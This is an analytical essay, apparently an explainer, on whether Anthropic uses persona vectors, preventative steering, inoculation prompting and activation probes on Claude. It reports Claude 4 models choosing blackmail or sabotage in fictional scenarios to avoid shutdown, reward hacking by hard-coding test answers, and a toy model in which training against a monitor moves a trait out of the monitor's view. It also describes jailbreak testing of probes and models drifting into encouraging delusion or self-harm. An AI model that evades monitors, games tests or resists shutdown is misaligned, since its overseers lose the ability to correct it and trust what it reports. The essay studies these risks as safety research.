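Projection difference would also need changes to work in reinforcement learning, because the responses there are the model's own, so the difference would average about zero. A developer could instead compare high-reward responses with low-reward ones, much as Xiao and Aranguri compared accepted and rejected responses. This might show whether the rewards favored an unwanted trait.

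### Tracing behavior back to the data

After bad behavior appears, Anthropic also looks for its causes in the training data. For example, researchers used text search to investigate overly aggressive actions by early versions of Mythos Preview. In some cases, the search let them attribute changes during post-training to data that had specifically reinforced very similar actions.

Anthropic suggests that the specific data may explain those cases better than any general internal mechanism. If so, a persona vector would have offered little advantage, because the problem was a particular habit that a text search could find. A text search works only if the behavior leaves recognizable words in the data, as a command to delete files does. It would be much less useful for sycophancy, which a model can express in many ways.

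Reading activations has helped Anthropic find faulty data at least once, when researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states to trace its replies in Russian to mismatched translations. But they were again investigating a known problem, and they used natural language autoencoders, not persona vectors.

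## Has preventative steering been used to train Claude?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has trained a Claude model with preventative steering. Anthropic has confirmed that it trains Claude with a closely related technique, inoculation prompting. Instead of adding a vector to the activations, this technique uses a training prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behavior. Anthropic had used it on Claude for more than six months before naming it in its system cards.

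### What Anthropic reports about steering and training

Anthropic describes Claude's training only briefly in its system cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lists "a variety of techniques," including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward, and a version in which an AI model supplies the preferences. For Claude Mythos Preview, it mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in Claude's constitution. Neither description mentions preventative steering or rules it out.

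Anthropic reports steering Mythos Preview to analyze it. The researchers added a vector at every token position, sometimes at several layers, and then had the model generate text. Preventative steering adds a vector in the same way but then updates the weights. In research code the difference is small. Tang and colleagues used a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a layer produces its output. By April 2026, then, Anthropic had persona vectors for a Claude model and a way of adding them to its activations. Adding them throughout a large training run would take more engineering, but probably not a prohibitive amount for a company that already reads activations during training.

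Anthropic's researchers also kept studying the method after the original paper. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, which Jack Lindsey mentored, measured its side effects. A company considering the method would want to know about them, but so would anyone with an academic interest in it.

These documents don't settle the question for every model. Anthropic's later system cards and risk reports could mention the method, as could an employee. Anthropic could also have tried it in its August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers, though that would show only that the company had experimented with it.

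### The statement about training signals

Anthropic comes closest to denying that it used preventative steering to train Claude in the Mythos Preview card. There it describes monitoring sparse autoencoder (SAE) features during reinforcement learning and writes that it "never used feature activations as a direct training signal."

In context, "feature activations" means the SAE readings that pipeline took while that model was being trained. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses "features" more loosely, for a group of candidates that includes persona vectors and emotion vectors. The statement could therefore cover persona-vector readings too, but even then it wouldn't rule out preventative steering.

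The training algorithm uses a training signal to measure how well the model is doing. A developer could use an activation reading as a training signal by lowering the reward, or raising the loss, whenever the monitor detected the trait. Preventative steering doesn't require activation readings, because the developer adds the same vector whatever the activations are. The loss still depends only on how well the model predicts the training text.

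The distinction matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. The earlier toy example can show this with a second direction added. Suppose the training data call for a total of 3 units of sycophancy, which the model can represent along either direction. The monitor reads the first, $w$, and misses the second, $u$. The losses for penalizing the monitor's reading and for preventative steering are

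$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w+u-3)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2, \qquad L_{\text{steering}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w+u+a-3)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $a$ is the amount the developer adds. Both directions start at 0.

| Training method | Monitor's reading ($w$) | Unmonitored direction ($u$) | Trait in the released model ($w+u$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
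| Penalty on the reading | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Preventative steering with $a = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the penalty, training moves the whole trait into the direction that the monitor misses. The monitor's reading falls to 0, but the model is as sycophantic as it would have been without the penalty. With steering, the data don't push the model along either direction, so training adds no sycophancy for the monitor to miss. In a real model, the penalty's effect would depend on how easily the model could represent the trait in another way.

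Anthropic takes a similar precaution with text. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card saying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with tests of behavior in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's alignment training. When they trained a model on scenarios resembling a test for blackmail and sabotage, it misbehaved less on that test, but separate audits found no improvement, so the test had become a less informative measure of the model's safety.

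A developer could follow all of these precautions and still use preventative steering. But if the added vector were too strong, training would shift the weights against the trait, and later readings along that vector would need a new baseline. A developer careful to keep monitors out of training might therefore hesitate to train with a vector it also uses for testing. Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence against preventative steering.

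### How inoculation prompting works

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding dataset in which each prompt shows one test and the solution passes it by hard-coding the expected answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples teaches a model to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." The model can then predict the hard-coded solution by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general. After training, the developer uses ordinary prompts again.

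The resemblance to preventative steering is clear from the loss on a single training example, with prompt $x$ and response $y$:

| Method | Loss on the example | Source of the unwanted behavior during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | $-\log p(y \mid x)$ | The weights |
| Inoculation prompting | $-\log p(y \mid x, r)$ | An added request, $r$ |
| Preventative steering | $-\log p_{\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}}(y \mid x)$ | An added vector, $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ |

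In both preventative steering and inoculation prompting, the developer supplies the behavior from outside, so the model doesn't have to learn it in its weights. Wichers and colleagues write that preventative steering "can be viewed as a variant of inoculation prompting." Both lines of work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Henry Sleight co-wrote both papers.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed data, generally with at least five training runs per result. In the most striking case, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model only on code that cheated by hard-coding solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the bad examples without learning to cheat.

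The other datasets taught a model to agree with the user's answer to a mathematics problem, to rate restaurants higher if a review mentioned ambiance, and to write abusive replies on Reddit. For the restaurant reviews, the best prompt restored most of the accuracy lost to the flawed data. On the Reddit data, four of the five prompts made replies less abusive than the simpler safeguard of training normally and adding a safety instruction afterward. Prompts unrelated to the bad behavior, such as a request to answer in English, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use doesn't alone explain the results.

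The prompts that brought out the most bad behavior before training tended to protect best against learning it. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 base model, none of the prompts brought out any cheating, so no correlation could be calculated. This pattern fits the toy example of preventative steering, in which the more of the trait the developer supplies, the less remains for the weights to learn. It also gives developers an easy way to choose a prompt before training.

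But the wording can matter a great deal. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" that way. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to behave badly when asked to. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a more worrying weakness. They trained a model on insecure code with a prompt telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved normally without a special prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought out broad misalignment. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it out to some degree. The model had still learned the bad behavior, but mostly confined it to certain contexts.

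Preventative steering might have the same weakness, because a prompt that moved the activations toward the trait could recreate the conditions of training and bring the trait back. The tests on open models mostly measured behavior without such a prompt, so they provide little evidence of whether this happens.

### Inoculation prompting in Claude's training

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic writes that it has used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset of our coding environments", including those most open to reward hacking, since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's prompts present reward hacking as acceptable in that environment, whereas Wichers and colleagues explicitly request the bad behavior.

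Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, which Wichers and colleagues didn't test. For that setting, they suggest having the model respond to the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation only when updating the weights. They also cite another group's finding that a similar method reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say in the card whether Claude sees the inoculation while working on the task or only during weight updates.

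Anthropic disclosed the practice by November 2025. Earlier documents either left it out or referred to it too vaguely for a reader to recognize.

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | System card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | A change to environment instructions, with no named technique |
| September 2025 | Revised version of that card | The same sentence about instructions |
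| October 2025 | Fellows' post on inoculation prompting | The technique, with no mention of its use in Claude |
| November 2025 | System card for Claude Opus 4.5 | Use in Claude since Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |

In May, Anthropic listed its measures against reward hacking, and one of them may be an early hint of inoculation prompting. Anthropic wrote that it had modified its environment instructions "to be more consistent with the reward signal." Wichers and colleagues later summarized inoculation prompting in similar terms: "we modify our instructions to align with our oversight." If a scoring program rewards passing the tests by any means, an instruction that permits this is more consistent with the reward.

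However, the sentence also has a more ordinary meaning. The instructions for a coding task might omit a function name that the tests expect, and an engineer could fix that by adding it. Someone reading the card in May 2025 would have had no reason to suspect anything more unusual. When Anthropic revised the card that September, it corrected several reward-hacking figures but left this sentence unchanged.

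Anthropic was already using inoculation prompting while it trained Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It disclosed this in the Opus 4.5 card in November, about six months after the first card for those models. The November card also refers to a recent Anthropic paper on reward hacking, which may have disclosed the practice slightly earlier. Since Anthropic was using the technique before the Fellows' October paper appeared, a method's publication date isn't a reliable guide to when the company began using it.

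It is hard to tell how much inoculation prompting helped. On coding problems chosen because Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on them, a classifier found hacks in 44% of that model's answers, 9% of Opus 4's and 4% of Sonnet 4's. But Anthropic had also improved its monitoring, fixed exploitable environments and adjusted the rewards. Inoculation prompting is also meant mainly to stop a model that has learned to hack from becoming worse in other ways, rather than to reduce hacking in training.

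### Teaching Claude good behavior

Most of the alignment training Anthropic has documented shows Claude what good behavior looks like. Kutasov and colleagues give the fullest account. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down.

They concluded that the training data hadn't taught the models to do this. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenarios Claude worked by itself with software tools. The model lacked guidance for that situation and apparently fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI characters behave, much of it from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

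An obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the AI does the right thing. This worked poorly until the researchers changed the responses to include the reasons for acting well. It was far more efficient to train on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misaligned behavior in the test scenarios |
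|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

*Results from Kutasov and colleagues, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.*

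The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

In another method, the researchers trained base models, which had not yet learned to chat, on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. About 12,000 of the stories emphasized good mental health, with characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. With a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

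Kutasov and colleagues also made the reinforcement-learning environments more varied by adding descriptions of software tools to conversations that didn't require tools and by writing more complex system prompts. These changes helped models learn to behave well in the test scenarios faster, by a small but significant amount.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. That model scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests, though Kutasov and colleagues warn that it could still misbehave in situations their tests don't cover. They also don't expect the techniques to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

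### Is there a role left for preventative steering?

Preventative steering is designed for training data that teach something useful along with something bad. Anthropic's exploitable coding environments fit that description, but inoculation prompting already addresses the problem there. The one small test of preventative steering in reinforcement learning also went badly.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the two methods seem about equally good. For their experiments on emergent misalignment, Riché and colleagues derived the steering vectors from the same prompts they used for inoculation, so the comparison is unusually direct. If the results are similar, most developers would choose the prompt, because it only requires editing the data. Wichers and colleagues make this argument for their own method. A vector might be better for a trait that is hard to put into an instruction, or for a model that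 doesn't follow instructions well, but the second advantage matters little for a model like Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the blackmail problem to a gap in the training data, so preventative steering would have had no harmful training signal to counteract. Steering might still have helped, since it lowered sycophancy and hallucination in the follow-up experiments even when the training data were harmless.

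Kutasov and colleagues describe doing something similar with text. One system prompt they tried, placed before examples of very well-behaved responses, told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The model had to learn to behave well despite this instruction, and they report that this lowered misalignment further. In terms of the toy example, the responses call for 0 units of ruthlessness, the prompt adds 2, and the weights have to learn −2. Anthropic's researchers therefore know that pushing a model toward a bad trait during training can make it better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues don't say whether any released model was trained this way.

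The best evidence that preventative steering was not used is their explanation of what changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. They say most of the updates to Claude's safety training data came from lessons learned from the methods above. The other changes they mention are "more prosaic improvements" to training data, environments and rewards. Preventative steering changes none of these, because it intervenes on the model's activations. Their list may be incomplete, and it is weaker evidence about the models that came after Opus 4.5.

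Anthropic probably didn't use preventative steering as a major part of training Opus 4.5, and there is less evidence about later models. If the company has used it at all, it was most likely in a short fine-tuning stage on data with a known side effect, such as new facts that encourage hallucination. Engineers could repeat such a short stage several times to find the right strength for the vector.

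## Does anything of this kind run on live conversations?

Anthropic reads Claude's activations while people use it, but the monitors it has described check for dangerous requests, such as for help with weapons or hacking, not for changes in character. It also announced a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that might have changed the live model's activations. The safeguard was meant to make the model less useful for building rival AI systems, and Anthropic replaced it within days. The closest thing to live use of persona vectors is a method for holding a model to its Assistant character, which researchers demonstrated on open models.

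### Probes on Claude's traffic

The live monitors came out of work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In Anthropic's earlier defense, separate language models read the text of every conversation, which was expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a linear probe, which reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. For each token, the probe calculates a score:

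$$z_t = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is a single list of the activations from all layers at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A high score suggests harm.

Apart from the constant and the scale, this is a projection along $\mathbf{w}$, the same calculation used for a persona-vector reading. Researchers find a persona vector by subtracting one average from another, but they find a probe's direction with a training algorithm that adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ until the scores separate harmful examples from harmless ones. The examples here concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

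Each training label covered a whole exchange, although a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd reading wouldn't condemn a whole conversation. In live use, a running average does the same job:

$$s_t = \beta z_t + (1-\beta)\,s_{t-1}$$

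Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, ordinary tokens score −4, and the cutoff is 0. A single token that scores 4 raises the average only to −2.4. The average crosses the cutoff after four such tokens in a row.

Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

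If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then weights the two scores about equally. From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, the researchers evaluated the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that decisions are recorded but not enforced. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The added computation was 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers had required.

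The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have refused by mistake, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. Missed attacks are harder to count. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. The probe would have worked less well by itself, because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

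By June 2026, Anthropic was also using a probe to screen all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use, according to the system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags. On ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes. They took 27 turns on average, which suggests that the intent of a long coding session isn't always obvious at the start.

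### Probes on Gemini's traffic

Google DeepMind has done something similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the findings informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Consulting a language model in the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain lowered the error rate further, though that result is quite uncertain.

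Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful passage in a long one. In a made-up example, ten harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.1, just above a cutoff of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. They got better results on long prompts with a design that keeps the highest scores instead of averaging. They warn that attackers who adapt to the probes still often succeed.

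### From misuse to character

Both companies' probes classify what a user is trying to get or what the model is giving them, rather than tracking a character trait, so even a perfectly even-tempered Claude could trigger them. But their use shows that reading activations across all of a product's traffic is practical, which removes one objection to live trait monitoring. Adding a few persona vectors to such a system would take almost no extra computation.

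Interpreting the readings would be the hard part. A user who asks for a convincing villain will probably raise the "evil" reading for a good reason. It is also less clear how to respond to an alarm than it is with dangerous requests. If someone asks for a nerve agent, a second classifier can confirm it and the product can refuse. If Claude has become slightly more sycophantic over 50 messages, there may be no single reply worth blocking. As in training, finding such a drift would mean comparing averages, either between early and late parts of long conversations or between one month's traffic and another's.

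Anthropic measures the emotional tone of Claude's conversations with real users by grading the text. For the June card, it used Clio, a tool that protects privacy by reporting only aggregate statistics, to run graders on 40,000 conversations per model from each of two products. Fable 5's tone was negative in 2.1% of conversations in the chat product, overwhelmingly because a task had gone wrong. In this part of the card, Anthropic mentions emotion probes only to discuss one hostile exchange from elsewhere in its analysis. It says it expects similar internal states to occur in live use when tasks fail.

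In training, by contrast, Anthropic had expanded its use of such probes since Claude Mythos Preview. For most of Mythos 5's post-training, it ran them on every reinforcement-learning transcript rather than only on a sample. As before, it used them to look for alarming episodes, and it says it never used the scores as a direct training signal.

Anthropic's researchers have also applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to records of the model's coding sessions inside the company. They wanted to see whether the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work. It seldom was in these sessions, though it often was in some training environments. This is useful evidence about how training differs from deployment, but the study used recorded sessions and did not monitor live conversations. It also measured a belief about the situation rather than a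 trait.

### "Response steering" and steering vectors

Changing activations in a live product is a bigger step than reading them, and Anthropic took it later than its vocabulary might suggest. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published the same month as the persona-vectors paper, lists "response steering" among the actions the company can take when a classifier detects a problem. This means adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, for example when a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, and doesn't involve steering vectors. The classifiers are versions of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned to detect such problems.

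The original system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated June 9, 2026, mentions steering vectors by name. Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 to the general public and wanted to restrict its use in several areas. Flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs would go to a weaker Claude model, and the user would know. Requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building pre-training software, would be handled differently.

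Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user," and Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Instead, they would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning." Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, trains small additions to a model's weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

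Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, so the original wording and traffic estimate now come from quotations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, quotes the same text as Willison. The revised card supports the general account because its list of changes records the replacement, and another section says the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities."

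### Why Anthropic reversed the safeguard

Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers whose systems posed similar risks without similar precautions. Willison found this justification far-fetched and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Because of the secrecy, an engineer who got a poor answer about chip design couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had held it back, and a researcher whom the system flagged by mistake wouldn't have known to appeal.

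*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, another forum post, is more sympathetic. It calls Anthropic's wish to keep Fable 5 out of rivals' model development legitimate, but describes the original, hidden safeguard as a serious mistake that the company fixed within 48 hours. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison) and said that the visible version would begin rolling out that week. The system card's list of changes dates the new description to June 11.

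Under the replacement, flagged requests about frontier development get the same treatment as the other restricted topics. Anthropic (2026) explains that the chat apps send these requests to the latest Claude Opus model, Opus 4.8 at the time, and now tell the user which model answered. Software that calls Claude directly gets a refusal with a reason by default, but its developers can have another model answer instead. Anthropic admits that it favored broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, so some harmless requests will be flagged.

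### What the episode says about persona vectors

The original wording shows that Anthropic was willing to use steering in a commercial product without telling the user. Anthropic probably also had the software to steer selected requests, since a company is unlikely to list a method for a model it is releasing that day if it can't run it. Having that software would make live persona steering easier to adopt, because it is one of the more expensive requirements.

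But "such as" introduces examples, and Anthropic didn't say which of them Fable 5 used. Adding an instruction to the prompt would fit the description. The later phrase "runtime modification" doesn't show which method was used, because all three can take effect while the model is running.

Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard made deployed instances of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, with apparent distress. It compares this to answer thrashing, in which a model keeps writing something other than what it intended. This sounds more like an effect of changing activations or weights than of adding an instruction, although a badly written instruction can also confuse a model. Anthropic tracked the problem with "internal distress probes" as well as outward signs, so the developers were reading activations while they worked on the safeguard, whatever method they were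 using to alter the model. Anthropic says the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress.

Even if Fable 5 did use a steering vector, it need not have been a persona vector, because the aim was to make the model worse at a type of engineering, not to change its character. A developer could build a vector for that by contrasting good and bad answers about chip design. A persona vector for a trait such as carelessness might also have worked, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests it used one.

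### The Assistant Axis

A study that Anthropic published in January 2026, *The Assistant Axis*, is much closer to the original idea. Its researchers wanted to know where the Assistant lay among the characters they had mapped in open models. They subtracted the average activation for the other characters from the average for the Assistant:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{m}_{\text{Assistant}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{others}}$$

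This is in effect a persona vector for the trait of being the Assistant. It closely matched the direction along which the characters differed most, with evaluators, consultants and analysts near one end and ghosts, hermits and leviathans near the other. The researchers found a very similar axis in base models, before any assistant training, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Some of the Assistant's character may therefore come from the people in the training text.

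Steering the models along the axis changed their behavior. When the researchers pushed them away from the Assistant end, some took on new identities completely, inventing human life stories and years of professional experience. Pushing them toward the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to a set of 1,100 jailbreak attempts.

Models also moved along the axis without anyone trying to move them. In thousands of simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted steadily away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Anthropic reports that the messages most likely to cause this drift included emotional confessions, demands that the model reflect on itself, and requests for a particular authorial voice. In one simulation, Qwen went from appropriate caution to encouraging a user's delusion of having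 awakened its consciousness. In another, Llama acted as a distressed user's romantic partner and later responded with encouragement when the user hinted at self-harm.

Steering every activation toward the Assistant might prevent this, but it would also interfere with conversations that were going well. The researchers' alternative, activation capping, acts only when the model leaves its normal range. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $c$ is the lower end of that range, one can write the correction as

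$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\; c - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the normal range starts at 5, a coding conversation has a projection of 6.8, and a drifted conversation has one of 2.8. Constant steering strong enough to bring the drifted conversation back into range has to add 2.2 to both.

| Conversation | Projection without intervention | With constant steering | With activation capping |
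|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.8 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Drifted | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

*A made-up example with a lower limit of 5.*

In the jailbreak tests, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by roughly 50% without lowering scores on capability benchmarks. It also prevented the harmful replies when the researchers reran the two troubling conversations. Because the user's messages stayed the same, the reruns don't show how a real person would have reacted to the more guarded answers.

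Activation capping involves both live monitoring and live steering, since it reads a projection at every token and changes the activation if the reading is too low. Running it on Claude would therefore count as live use of a persona vector. Anthropic's post offers a public demonstration where people can compare a capped model with an ordinary one, but it doesn't describe capping as part of any Claude product.

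To use it there, engineers would have to calculate a new axis from Claude's own activations, which should be feasible after the pre-release work on Mythos Preview. A more awkward problem is that many users want Claude to leave its usual character. A novelist who asks for a frightening ghost needs the model to move toward the far end of the axis, and the researchers found that only some of the characters at that end complied with harmful requests. A cap tight enough to stop the dangerous ones could also make the ghost sound like Claude's usual character, and a capability benchmark probably wouldn't measure that loss.

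## What does silence in the public documents show?

Anthropic has reported using persona vectors in pre-release testing, but none of the documents discussed so far reports their use at the other four stages of adoption. How strongly that silence counts against use depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to report it. Anthropic would be fairly likely to report using the method in testing, but unlikely to report using it to screen data. No law in force when Anthropic wrote these documents required it to publish its training methods.

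### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If $U$ means that Anthropic uses a method and $S$ means that its documents don't mention it, then

$$P(U \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(S \mid U)\,P(U) + P(S \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

Here $P(U)$ is the prior, the probability one would give before looking at the documents. A company seldom has reason to mention a method it doesn't use, so $P(S \mid \text{not } U)$ is close to 1. The answer then depends on the prior and on how often companies leave out methods they do use.

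As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30 of 100 companies use some method, which gives a prior of 30%. If 60% of the users don't report it, 18 users and 70 non-users are silent, so a silent company has an 18 in 88 chance of being a user, or about 20%. If only 20% of the users don't report it, the chance falls to 6 in 76, or about 8%. If no user reports it, the chance stays at 30%.

Ten documents that don't mention the method can be hardly more informative than one if a single decision kept it out of all of them. They would be much more informative if each omission were a separate decision. Suppose each company publishes ten system cards, and the companies that use the method decide separately for each card whether to mention it, leaving it out 60% of the time. Very few of them would leave it out of all ten, and the chance that a company uses the method despite never mentioning it would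 fall to about 0.3%.

Now suppose that half of the users write every card from a template with no place for such methods, while the other half omit the method from 20% of their cards. A user's first card still has a 60% chance of omitting the method, so the omission still lowers the estimate from 30% to 20%. Nine more cards without the method lower it only to about 18%, because the 15 users with the template never mention the method.

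Anthropic's descriptions of training look much more like the second case. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview card that the model went through "substantial" post-training "with the goal of" making it an assistant that follows Claude's constitution. In the Opus 5 card three months later, Anthropic changed these phrases to "rigorous" and "aimed at". The edit added no information about the training, so the lack of detail about techniques in the second card adds almost no evidence to the same lack in the first.

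### Where the cards go into detail

Anthropic devotes far more space to studying a model's internals than to explaining how it trained the model.

| System card | Description of post-training in the training section | Analysis of model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Two sentences, naming two techniques | 10 to 15 pages, in three places |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | One sentence, naming no technique | About 32 pages |
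| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | One sentence, naming no technique | About 5 pages |

A tool that mattered to the Mythos Preview analysis would have had a good chance of being mentioned in its 32 pages. Writers with only five pages might well leave out a tool that produced nothing striking. A single sentence on post-training is too short to cover most techniques, including preventative steering.

Anthropic discloses some training techniques elsewhere in its documents, usually because they help explain a safety finding. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that it removed categories of training environments and data that it suspected of making the model more aware of being tested. This appears about 80 pages after the training section, in a discussion of evaluation awareness. If Anthropic had used preventative steering against sycophancy, any disclosure of it would most likely appear next to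 the sycophancy results.

### The chance of a report at each stage

The percentages below are rough judgments. The last column uses an invented prior of 30% for every stage, so its values differ only because the chance of a report differs.

| Stage | Chance that Anthropic would report it | A 30% prior after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | 60% | 15% |
| Monitoring during training | 50% | 18% |
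| Data selection | 15% | 27% |
| Intervention in training | 40% | 20% |
| Use on live conversations | 50% | 18% |

Testing gets the highest figure because Anthropic named persona vectors in the Mythos Preview card even though they contributed to only one set of experiments. The figure would be higher for a card with a long section on internals and lower for one like Opus 5's. Anthropic described its activation monitoring during training in detail, but that was the first time it had done such monitoring at that scale, and it might give a routine measurement less attention.

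Data selection gets the lowest figure because Anthropic describes its filters only in a standard sentence. The evidence on interventions in training is mixed. Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed several changes to its training, but it used inoculation prompting for about six months before naming it in a system card. Live use is also hard to judge. Anthropic mentioned steering vectors in connection with a Fable 5 safeguard that it didn't intend users to notice, but it would have less to explain about a monitor that only reads activations.

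An explicit denial is better evidence than silence, and Anthropic has published one that may cover data selection. In its Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it doesn't train against "any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring", with two exceptions. A technical error let reward code see the model's written reasoning, and some fine-tuning data, based on transcripts from earlier models, went through filters that could read the chain of thought. The second exception shows that Anthropic apparently counts filtering data with a monitor as training against it, so it should have listed any filter that scored examples with persona vectors as a third exception.

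The inference is not certain. In the same document, Anthropic reports filtering fine-tuning data with the text-reading tools it uses to monitor reinforcement learning, yet says it doesn't "directly train against" those monitors. It evidently doesn't count every filter as training against a monitor, and it might not call a persona-vector score "monitoring" at all. Still, the statement is better evidence about Mythos Preview's data than the word "classification" in the system card.

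### What the law requires

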